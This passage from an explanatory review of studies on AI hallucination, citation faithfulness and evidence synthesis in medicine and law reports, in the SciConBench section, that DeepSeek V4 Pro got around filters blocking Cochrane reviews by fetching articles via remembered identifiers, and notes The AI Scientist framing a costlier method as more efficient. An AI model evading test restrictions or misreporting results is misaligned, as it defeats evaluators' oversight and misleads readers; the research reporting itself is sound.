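Search removed about four fifths of the wrong references for both models. Among claims with a real reference, it also reduced the unsupported share, from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Claude. The second row doesn't show this improvement for GPT-5.2 because search gave more claims a real reference, so more claims could be counted as unsupported. The same problem arises with reasoning errors. Search reduced invented references more reliably than it reduced unsupported claims.

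Some of the gap between the two models may come from what they cite. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model that cites such a paper has presumably seen only an abstract or preview, so the details it gets wrong would count as search errors under the definition used here.

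Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer also turned up again later in the conversation, since the model's previous answers are part of its input. Even without search, thinking lowered GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8%. More thinking isn't always better, though. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 28.8% of claims at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

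The benchmark's definition of hallucination excludes reasoning errors such as 1 + 1 = 3, so these results can't show whether search affects those errors. Both models are from late 2025, and hallucination rates may be quite different for their successors.

### Google's AI Overviews

Many people encounter a model's citations in the AI Overview at the top of a Google search, often without having asked for an AI answer. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. A model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split these into claims and compared 98,020 of them with the cited pages. About one in nine (11.0%) lacked proper support:

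- For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, but its sources named only other sellers.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. An overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while its own source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other, for example on the year of a film.

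The true rate could be lower. The researchers didn't collect the text of social media pages, and if those pages support every claim that might depend on them, the rate falls to about 5.3%. Weather pages had often changed by the time the crawler reached them, which is why only 48% of claims in the climate category matched their sources. But the test was lenient in one way, because a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page.

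Unsupported claims also tend to occur together. Forty-two percent of overviews had none. An overview has about 13 claims on average, so only around a fifth would have had none if each claim independently had an 11% chance of lacking support.

For medical questions, the measured rate of support depends heavily on the test. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which covers 3,474 medical overviews, estimates that the cited text supports only 56.7% of the statements that could be scored (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). That study checked each statement against its own citations, not against every page cited in the overview. Each of its statements may also contain several facts, and Xu and colleagues' health sample was small, at 74 overviews. The lower figure is probably the better guide for someone who clicks the link next to a sentence.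 In the medical overviews, 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no citation.

A credible website makes it more likely that what the model reads is true, but the model can still report it wrongly. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the websites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all first-page results, although the top three results scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. But Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources was largely independent of whether they supported the claims.

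### Citations added after the answer

A citation can support a true claim and still mislead readers about where the answer came from if it doesn't record what the model relied on. This happens in systems that look for sources only after writing the answer, and in systems where the model reads documents first but a separate search supplies the citations.

A model that writes its citations as part of the answer might do better. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. They worry most about post-rationalization, in which the model already has an answer and looks for a document to fit it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from memory and cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because the page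 contains that word.

They tested this on Command R+, a model from the company Cohere that was trained for RAG:

1. The model answered real search queries from five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document, where it had no factual context.
3. The model answered again with the altered document in its input.
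4. If the same phrase appeared in the new answer, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered document for it.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized. The experiment doesn't support that number, because it measures how often planting a phrase in a document leads the model to cite it, and ordinary documents contain no planted phrases. It also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model could have taken "Emperor penguin" from the original passage and then cited every document in which the words appeared. The result is better evidence that the model, Command R+, often chose its citations by matching words. The set-up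 may have encouraged this, because the model first wrote an answer without citations and then a version with them.

Changing the fact itself would be a more direct test. If the copy of Alder's annual report in the input is changed to give revenue of $500 million, and the model still answers $478 million and cites the report, the figure didn't come from there. Wallat and colleagues mention such a test but ran only the planted-phrase test, on a single model from 2024.

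How much this matters depends on how people use the citation. Someone who opens the annual report and finds the figure has little reason to care whether the model read it there. It matters more for someone who doesn't open the report and takes the link as a sign that the model consulted it. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where documents are hard to interpret and a quick look may not show whether they support the answer.

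### How deep research systems lose track of sources

In a deep research system, a claim may pass through several models before it reaches the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone. Searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator coordinates the work and assembles the final report. Any of them can distort a claim or drop its citation.

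To find where an error began, Hirsch and colleagues test each agent only against its own inputs. They sort mistakes into four types:

- Hallucination: the inputs don't support the sentence.
- Reliance on uncited input: they do, but only through a note that has no citation.
- Uncited output: the note had a citation, and the agent dropped it.
- Insufficient citations: the agent kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

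They applied this to 20 research tasks on three open-source systems. The judge, again a version of GPT-5 mini, gave the same label as human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the report that their citations support | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Orchestrator's sentences with a mistake, judged by its own inputs | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
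| Errors in the report traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors in the report that are hallucinations | 31% | 11% | 95% |

In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator, although the researcher agents made mistakes in 70.8% of their sentences. One reason is that much of what the researchers write never reaches the report. Another is that the tracing starts at the final report and stops at the first failing agent it reaches, so if a researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled the same claim, the error is attributed to the orchestrator. The same happens when the orchestrator relies on a note that a researcher left uncited. Perfecting the researchers' notes could therefore fix more than the remaining 15% of errors.

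About 69% of AI-Q's errors were citation mistakes, where the system had support for the sentence but didn't cite it correctly. Those sentences may well be true, so a report in which 41% of sentences fail a citation check could contain far fewer false sentences. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the internal numbers of its own notes instead of web pages, which looks more like an ordinary software bug than a failure of understanding.

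The hallucinations are more serious, and they probably include some reasoning errors. Any sentence that the inputs don't support fails the test, whether it contains an invented statistic or a conclusion that goes further than the notes allow. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on the small model gpt-oss-20b, the typical failure was an invented precise statistic attached to a real source.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One replaced the researchers' notes with passages copied from the sources, since copied passages had an error rate of only 3.8%. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Both raised the share of supported sentences from about 64.5% to nearly 70% without reducing the quality of the reports. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so a gain of 5 points is only suggestive. The copied passages also raised citation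 precision, a measure of whether the given citations are appropriate, from 87.6% to 94.1%.

### Whether unsupported citations are built in

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that no amount of scale or better training can fix unsupported citations, because the cause lies in how retrieval works. Retrievers commonly rank documents by cosine similarity, which is the same in both directions:

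cos(a, b) = cos(b, a)

Support can run in only one direction. "All of Alder's divisions grew" supports "Alder's retail division grew", but the second sentence doesn't support the first. A paper that finds a treatment effective and one that finds it useless mention the same treatment and symptom, so a search for one tends to return both. Rasheed and colleagues add that opposing findings become hard to distinguish when a system averages their vectors.

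A similarity score can't show whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim, as the paper argues, but the whole system may still be able to. In ordinary RAG, the retriever only chooses what the model reads, and the passages then enter the input as separate texts, not as an average. A model can read two papers that disagree and identify which one supports the claim. The paper is a perspective piece and has no new measurements of how often models do this.

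Other measurements are evidence against a fixed limit. In *HalluHard*, the share of Claude's real references that failed to support the claim fell from 74% to 24% with search. Rasheed and colleagues themselves cite an audit in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. That is a wide spread if the fault comes from a design the systems share. The choice of model also seems to matter. When summarizing single documents, MS-Agent's searcher made mistakes in 0.9% of the sampled sentences and TrajectoryKit's in 14.9%. Hirsch and colleagues attribute the difference to the underlying model, although they didn't test this by swapping the models.

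Even Claude with search left 30% of its claims on research questions without proper support, and better models could reduce the rate of unsupported claims without ever bringing it to zero. But the evidence so far shows only that the problem has not been fixed, which does not mean it cannot be.

Rasheed and colleagues have a second argument, independent of the first. Even if a report is entirely correct, its users need to know which source supports which claim, and a bigger model doesn't remove that need. An automated report is worth having only if checking it takes much less effort than writing it. They propose that systems store a graph that links every claim to its sources through the inferences in between and marks each link as supporting or contradicting. Reviewers could then measure how many claims have a complete path to their sources, how many citations support the claims they're attached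 to, and how many conflicts between sources the report discloses.

Ordinary citations leave out the inferences between the evidence and the conclusion. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case from The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own experiments and writes them up as papers. The goal was to train a neural network using less computation, without losing accuracy. The new method was more accurate but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time. The paper still presented the result as improved training efficiency, with the accuracy as its main evidence. Checking the accuracy figure against the experiment's records would not have exposed the mistake, because the figure was correct. Independent evaluators found the mistake by spending hours going through the code and logs by hand.

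## Drawing a conclusion from many sources

Synthesis means reaching one conclusion from many sources that differ in quality, disagree and leave gaps. No single passage contains the answer, and a model that has read every source correctly must still decide how much weight to give each one. A summary does not require this decision, because it can report each source in turn without choosing between them. Neither does a multi-hop question, because its answer follows once the model has the right facts.

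Researchers mostly study this in medicine, where experts publish systematic reviews. A systematic review collects the relevant trials on a question, judges their quality and states a conclusion, which researchers can compare with a model's.

### Three trials of one drug

Suppose there are three trials of a drug meant to prevent relapses of an illness. All three are invented.

| Trial | People per group | Relapsed with the drug | Relapsed without it | Difference (points) | 95% confidence interval |
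|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20% | 45% | −25 | −45 to −5 |
| B | 60 | 25% | 45% | −20 | −37 to −3 |
| C | 1,000 | 30% | 31% | −1 | −5 to +3 |

In A and B, the patients knew whether they were taking the drug and reported their own relapses. In C, neither patients nor doctors knew. No trial recorded side effects.

A model could write that two of the three trials found a statistically significant reduction, that the average reduction across the trials was 15 points, and that no trial found more relapses with the drug. Each claim is true and could be correctly cited. But together they don't show that the drug prevents many relapses, because treating the trials equally gives the 80 people in A as much weight as the 2,000 in C.

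The usual correction weights each trial's difference d by its precision, where SE is the standard error:

pooled difference = Σ(w × d) / Σw, with w = 1/SE²

Trial C then gets 91% of the weight. The pooled difference is −2.9 points, with an interval from −6.8 to +0.9, so the drug may do nothing.

This formula assumes that the drug has the same true effect in every trial. If it did, chance would produce differences as large as those among the three results less than 1% of the time, so the assumption is doubtful. A common alternative, the random-effects model, lets the true effect vary between trials and weights the trials more evenly. It gives −13 points, with an interval from −30 to +4. A code interpreter can compute both estimates instantly, but someone has to choose between them. The large effects come only from A and B, the small trials in which patients knew what they were taking, so a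 careful reviewer would probably suspect bias in both. The reviewer would conclude that the drug makes little difference to relapses and that its safety is unknown.

A model could reach the wrong conclusion by never finding C (a search error), by overlooking that the patients in A and B knew their treatment (a reading error), or by counting trials instead of weighing them (a reasoning error). The report might read the same in all three cases.

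### Models given the right studies

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the searching from the task by giving 24 models the studies behind 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international organization whose reviews many doctors treat as the standard. Each of the 284 questions asks whether a treatment makes an outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the effect is uncertain or the data insufficient.

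The strongest model, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% correctly. Missing studies can't explain most of the errors, although two thirds of the articles were available only as abstracts. Models with extra training in reasoning didn't reliably do better, and none of the models showed much scepticism towards weak studies.

The models were more accurate when the evidence was more certain and when a larger share of the studies individually pointed to the review's answer. This is roughly what we would expect if they are better at reading studies than at weighing them. However, DeepSeek V3 estimated that share by answering each question from one study at a time, so the link between the share and accuracy is partly circular for that model. All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

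### SciConBench

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) also had the models do the searching. Their test, SciConBench, had 9,214 questions by October 2026. Each question comes from the stated objectives of a Cochrane review, and the reference answer is the review's conclusion. The main experiment used 268 reviews published after January 2025, too late to be in the training data of the eight systems tested.

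Each system wrote a paragraph, which other models split into atomic facts, meaning single pieces of information. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared those facts with the review. The score, factual F1, combines two measures:

precision = share of the system's facts that agree with the review × (1 − share that contradict it)

recall = share of the facts in the authors' conclusion that the system's paragraph covers

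F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a paragraph has 20 facts, of which 10 agree with the review, 2 contradict it and 8 don't appear in it. Precision is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If the paragraph covers 4 of the 10 facts in the review's conclusion, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.42. A system's final score is its average F1 over all questions, so a score of 0.337 doesn't mean a third of its conclusions were right.

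| Factual F1 | Closed-book | Open search | Review blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 deep research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini deep research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Sonar Deep Research (100 questions) | – | 0.351 | 0.237 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DR Tulu | – | 0.175 | 0.145 |

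With open search, a system could find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion. To prevent this, the researchers filtered out Cochrane's websites, anything containing "Cochrane" or the review's title, and search results newer than the review. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they tested later, got around these filters by using a review's identifier from memory to fetch the article from a database, until the researchers blocked this.

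### What blocking the review changed

Every system scored 0.02 to 0.17 lower with the review blocked. More surprisingly, with the review blocked, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse with search than without it (the closed-book column), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about the same.

Jung and colleagues also tested four open-weight models in all three settings, which makes seven models with a closed-book score. On average, open search raised their F1 by 0.08, while search with the review blocked lowered it by 0.003. By this measure, search helped these models almost only when it could return a synthesis that experts had already made.

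That result partly supports the common view and partly counts against it. Most models reached better conclusions when they had access to a Cochrane review, which already states the inference, but access to the underlying studies didn't noticeably help them make the inference themselves.

There are two reasons for caution. The open-weight models may have seen some of the reviews in training, which would raise their closed-book scores and hide a real gain from search. The filter also removed some legitimate pages, though this was rare in the 150 tool outputs checked by hand.

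Most people who ask a medical question would want the system to find the review, so the researchers ran the same questions on three consumer products without blocking anything. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522, Google's AI Overview 0.384 and its AI Mode 0.361. None of the three came close to reproducing the experts' answer, even though it was on the open web.

### How far to trust the score

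Jung and colleagues scored the review authors' own conclusions as if a system had written them. The F1 was 0.95, so the scoring itself lowers results only slightly. That figure isn't a human benchmark, because another expert would choose and word the facts differently. A doctor working independently might score well below 0.95, but nobody has measured this.

A true statement that doesn't appear in the review counts against the system. Of the facts that o3 deep research wrote with the review blocked, 45.0% agreed with the review, 6.3% contradicted it and 48.7% did neither. Excluding that last group, 88% agreed with the review. Some facts in the excluded group may be wrong, but the score can't distinguish them from true additions.

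Recall doesn't have this problem. The same system covered only 31.5% of the facts in the authors' conclusions, so the evidence that its answers are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that they are inaccurate.

The labels are also uncertain. Two doctors agreed on 69% of the precision labels and 83% of the recall labels, and the judge model agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. Random disagreement matters less when comparing systems, since each system produced thousands of facts. A bigger problem would be if the judge regularly missed medical synonyms, because that would penalize systems that paraphrase freely.

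The study's most alarming figure is that, with the review blocked, 73% of o3 deep research's conclusions contradicted the review at least once. But each conclusion had about 30 facts. If each fact independently had a 6.3% chance of contradicting the review, 86% of conclusions would contain a contradiction. A system can lower this percentage just by writing less, and DR Tulu, the weakest system by F1, has the lowest percentage. It matters more whether the contradicted fact is a detail or the main verdict.

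### Where the conclusions went wrong

Sometimes the main conclusion is wrong. In one example, o3 deep research wrote that large trials of early open surgery for bleeding in the brain found no significant improvement in survival or recovery. According to the Cochrane review, surgery to remove the clot may reduce deaths and improve recovery. The o3 sentence may well be accurate about the trials it names, but it is a misleading answer to the question because it suggests that surgery does not help.

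In another, Gemini 3 Pro claimed "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure, prevents heart disease. The review rated the evidence on major outcomes such as heart attacks as low or very low certainty. Both systems had open search when they made these mistakes.

To find where such errors begin, Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen logs of the models' work. They found synthesis failures in 18 and retrieval failures in 6, so at least four logs had both. The sample is small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals (68–99% for synthesis and 12–54% for retrieval) don't overlap.

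The way the researchers sorted the failures is a bigger concern. They note that the stronger models found relevant evidence but covered it incompletely. The researchers apparently didn't count incomplete coverage alone as a retrieval failure. Under the definition used here, a missing trial is a search error, and leaving out trial C would be enough to reverse the conclusion about the invented drug.

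The synthesis failures also include precise effect sizes that appear in no retrieved source. Those are factual errors, so the logs aren't evidence that reasoning errors outnumber factual errors by three to one. The other common failure is closer to bad reasoning. Models claimed that a treatment works when the evidence was "very uncertain", in some cases after retrieving the review that called it uncertain.

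### Errors in deep research reports

Outside medicine, researchers rarely have an expert conclusion to compare a report with, so they look for faults in the report and the steps that led to it. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to examine how each of two systems handled 100 research tasks. A report could have more than one error.

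| Reports with each error, out of 100 | Open Deep Research (GPT-5) | Step Deep Research (Step-3.5-Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a contradiction or leaned too heavily on one source | 10 | 23 |
| Filled a gap with unsupported content | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted from the question | 51 | 7 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

The two systems fail in such different ways that there is probably no typical error for this kind of task. They differ in both model and software, so it is unclear which of these explains the different failures. GPT-5 also judged reports that GPT-5 had written, which may have made it lenient. The scores for overall report quality were close, at 0.54 for Open Deep Research and 0.48 for Step Deep Research on a scale from 0 to 1, even though one system had more than three times as many clean reports as the other.

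One report on whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year benefits its region contains several errors. It put the direct economic impact of Rapid City's airport at $153 million without mentioning that a search result had given $295 million. It also quoted ratios of 0.0114 and 0.005 jobs per seat, then estimated 1,560 jobs for 500,000 seats, when those ratios give 5,700 and 2,500. A code interpreter could have done that multiplication, but it couldn't have determined which Rapid City figure to trust.

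Yu and colleagues also examined deep search, where an agent looks for one hard-to-find answer. By their labels, GPT-5 mini failed 290 of 403 such tasks. It stopped searching too early in 174 of those failures and overlooked evidence it had already retrieved in only 6. The error categories partly create the apparent contrast between deep search, limited by search, and research reports, limited by synthesis, because the list of errors for reports has no entry for a failed search.

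In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked every claim and planned step in runs by six systems, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. They chose 100 questions that tend to provoke errors, so their error rates are higher than ordinary users would see. Between 10% and 15% of claims had no support in anything the system had retrieved. The five systems whose plans were visible failed to address 4–28% of the conditions in the questions, but fewer than 4% of their planned steps strayed from what the user wanted.

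The last figure looks inconsistent with the 51 reports out of 100 that drifted in the other study. The difference may come from counting steps in one study and whole reports in the other. In OpenAI's system, 3.85% of steps strayed. If a run has 20 steps and each strays independently at that rate, 54% of runs will contain at least one stray step.

Zhan and colleagues found that the systems relied mostly on material from early in the run, even when later searches found better sources. This is a danger for synthesis, because a system that found trials A and B first might reach a conclusion before it found trial C.

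They also report a preference for repeated information. Among the most relevant material, the systems ignored 84% of small groups of similar passages and 74% of large ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a group counted as used if the system used any passage in it, so large groups had more chances to count. If every passage had the same 5% chance of being used, a system with no preference for repetition would still ignore 86% of groups of three and 74% of groups of six.

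The systems also struggled when the evidence was incomplete. The researchers altered 25 of the study's questions so that no answer existed. Google's system never recognized that these questions were unanswerable. Salesforce's rejected 80% of them, but it got none of the 25 answerable questions right, so it seems to have been generally reluctant to answer. OpenAI's scored 28% on both kinds.

### One-sided answers

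A system can also reach a slanted conclusion because of how the user asks. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search and deep research systems on 168 debate questions. Many of the questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", lean to one side. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against.

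Among the deep research systems, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Copilot's Think Deeper mode. The test is lenient, since a report passes if it contains one opposing sentence, and GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements.

A one-sided answer can be reasonable, because someone who asks why something is true has asked for reasons, and on some questions the evidence favours one side. GPT-5's deep research failed more clearly when it gave opposite one-sided answers to opposite framings of the same debate. The evidence hadn't changed, so the wording must have determined which part of it the system presented. With the invented drug, "Why does it prevent relapses?" could produce a report on A and B, and "Why doesn't it work?" could produce one on C, both with flawless citations.

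More searching may help somewhat. GPT-5's ordinary search mode gave one-sided answers 69.7% of the time, 15 points more than its deep research mode. Venkit and colleagues collected these results in August 2025, and the products have changed since.

### Newer models and possible remedies

In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven newer models on 185 recent reviews, with access to the reviews blocked. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, clearly above the earlier best of 0.337, though on different questions. The other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. One of these, Claude Opus 5.5, had the highest recall of the seven (0.481) but the lowest precision (0.264). SciConBench's public dashboard now tracks new models every month on both a fixed core set and new reviews, which should make later scores easier to compare.

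Longer conclusions covered more of the reference facts, but a smaller share of the facts they stated was supported, so writing more is not a remedy. A stronger model may not be enough either. When Zhan and colleagues put a stronger model into one of their systems, the same patterns of failure persisted.

Reading whole sources looks more promising. DR Tulu, a small model trained to do research, used 93% of its tool calls to fetch short excerpts from papers and almost never opened a page. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model of similar size, opened pages in 29% of its calls and scored 0.248 with the review blocked, against DR Tulu's 0.145. But the models differ in other ways, and DR Tulu struggled to follow the instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading.

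Other proposals have not yet been tested. Jung and colleagues suggest training models to preserve the certainty stated in their sources, leave out studies that don't fit the question and report only statistics that a source contains. Yu and colleagues suggest making retrieval, reconciling sources and writing separate stages. A fair test of either idea would give two versions of a system the same studies and compare their conclusions, because otherwise better search could be mistaken for better judgment.

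## Expert judgment in law, medicine and forecasting

The three trials of the invented drug don't show whether it prevents relapses, but a doctor must still decide whether to prescribe it. Judgment here means choosing when the evidence doesn't settle the answer. A lawyer advising a client on an untested point of law has to do this, and so does a bank deciding whether to lend to Alder.

Errors of judgment are hard to score. If a bank estimates a 90% chance that a borrower will repay and the borrower defaults, the estimate may have been careless, or it may have been sound and this was one of the 10% of cases where a default was expected. Forecasting studies address this by averaging scores over many questions once the outcomes are known. Studies of law and medicine mostly ask experts to grade the work, and experts often disagree.

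### A trial with law students

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) compared two tools that ought to fix different faults. Vincent AI bases its answers on legal sources it retrieves. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, plans at length before it answers but has no legal database. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports that 127 law students each did two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI, in random order. The tasks included writing a legal memo and analysing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism.

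LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that both tools raised the overall quality of the work on four of the six tasks, Vincent by 8–15% and o1-preview by 10–28%. Only o1-preview clearly deepened the legal analysis, on three tasks. The work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, compared with 3 for Vincent. Students without AI produced 4, according to *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from vLex, which makes Vincent.

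This is what the common view predicts, since the retrieval tool kept hallucinations low and the reasoning model improved the reasoning. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because hallucinations were rare in every condition, each of which covered about 254 pieces of work. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucinate, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. The difference between Vincent's 3 hallucinations and the unaided students' 4 is too small to mean anything, although vLex advertises it as a win over humans.

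The design also can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because no group used the same model with and without it, and the two tools differ in more than their access to legal sources. Vincent, for example, also supplies ready-made prompts. Schwarcz and colleagues expect retrieval combined with a reasoning model to do better than either alone, but they did not test the combination.

One result is weak evidence that they are right. Neither tool consistently improved accuracy, except for o1-preview when the task centred on a single document supplied with the assignment. If the students gave the model that document, the clearest gain in accuracy came from strong reasoning applied to text in the input.

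A later test found no advantage for specialized tools. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered 80% of legal research questions accurately in July 2025, while the legal tools scored 78–81%.

### Real cases, wrongly described

Companies have advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieve real cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three such tools in spring 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

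The table also shows two of the causes they identified. The last two rows, calculated from the others, give each cause as a share of all questions.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinations involving poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving a reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
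| Poor retrieval, share of all questions | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Reasoning error, share of all questions | 5% | 20% | 8% |

Poor retrieval led to hallucinations on almost the same share of questions for Westlaw and Lexis. It accounts for a much smaller share of Westlaw's hallucinations because Westlaw more often mishandled the cases it found. Some of that difference is due to length, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219. If every word carried the same risk, Lexis answers of Westlaw's length would contain a hallucination about 26% of the time instead of 17%.

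All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two is the closest either legal study comes to testing one model with and without retrieval. The comparison is still loose, because Westlaw's tool adds its own prompts and processing and declines more questions. When the Westlaw and Practical Law tools answered directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

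Most of the published examples involve real cases:

- Westlaw cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives a borrower's collateral has got back part of the money lent. The Supreme Court held the opposite.
- Westlaw credited a court with recognizing players' intellectual property in the game Second Life. The court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game.
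- Westlaw claimed that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.
- Lexis described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision that struck it down.

Magesh and colleagues count the Second Life answer as a reasoning error, but by the definitions used here it is a reading error, because the passage made clear who was speaking. Their figures for reasoning errors therefore include misreadings. The claim about Nebraska is harder to classify. A lawyer would reject it without opening either case, because lawyers know how American courts rank. A model might lack that knowledge or fail to apply it.

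Some of the searches failed because of poor legal analysis. One question was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Practical Law retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the issue was negligence. It had to identify that issue before it could search well, so the retrieval error began as a reasoning error, as it did with the agent that searched for NBC instead of CBS.

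These questions test only part of a lawyer's judgment. Most have an answer that a careful researcher could find, and a second person who independently graded 48 of the responses agreed with the first grader on 85% of them. Answering the questions takes judgment about which authority governs, because courts overrule one another and a rule can hold in one state but not another. Magesh and colleagues point out that some legal questions are so new that no set of documents settles them. Their study can't show how well the tools answer those questions. The companies have also updated their products since the study.

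### Finding and choosing medical evidence

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a clean comparison. GPT-4o and the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered 200 medical questions, once without retrieval and once with 16 passages retrieved from sources such as research abstracts, guidelines and textbooks. Half the questions came from patients, and half were detailed cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts separately judged the retrieved passages, the models' choice of which passages to use, and the final answers.

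Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. Together, the passages supported 33% of the facts that a good answer required. Retrieval worked less well for the exam-style cases than for the patients' questions, apparently because a long history full of symptoms makes a poor search query.

The models then selected poorly from the available passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones per question. It left about half of the relevant passages unused, and Llama left nearly three quarters.

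Retrieval did not improve the answers. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were fully correct fell from 68% to 62%, though with 200 questions that drop could be chance. On a larger set of exam questions, GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed (71.1% without retrieval and 70.5% with it), while Llama's fell from 49.4% to 45.8%. The experts agreed only moderately about which statements were true, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But each expert judged all four answers to a question, so the comparison between the answers is more reliable than the absolute figures.

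The next table shows how often the answers included a required fact, depending on what happened to the evidence for it.

| Required facts included | GPT-4o, closed-book | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama, closed-book | Llama, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage found and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Passage found but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| No supporting passage found | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

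The contrast between the top two rows probably overstates the value of choosing passages well, because a model that includes a fact is more likely to cite the passage behind it. The last row, where the search found nothing useful, doesn't have this problem. Both models left out facts there that they had included when given no documents, and Llama lost 6.5 points. The irrelevant passages seem to have kept Llama from using facts it could produce without them.

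Retrieval also could not have helped GPT-4o much. The passages supported a third of the required facts, and the model already included about two thirds of those without retrieval. Even perfect use of the evidence would have added only about 11 points.

Kim and colleagues tried two repairs. They trained a filter on the experts' labels to remove irrelevant passages, and they had the model draft an answer first and use the draft as the search query. Together, the repairs raised Llama's score by up to 12.0 points over its closed-book score on one exam, and GPT-4o's by up to 6.6 on another. These are the best results from six retrieval depths, so they somewhat overstate the typical gain. GPT-4o gained nothing on the three exams where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

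The study separates finding evidence from choosing it, but covers only briefly how to apply it to a patient. Exam cases describe invented patients and have settled answers, whereas a real patient may have two other illnesses, dislike the usual treatment and be unlike anyone in the trials. Both models date from 2024, and a model from late 2026 that searches repeatedly would probably be better at finding and choosing evidence.

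### The Brier score

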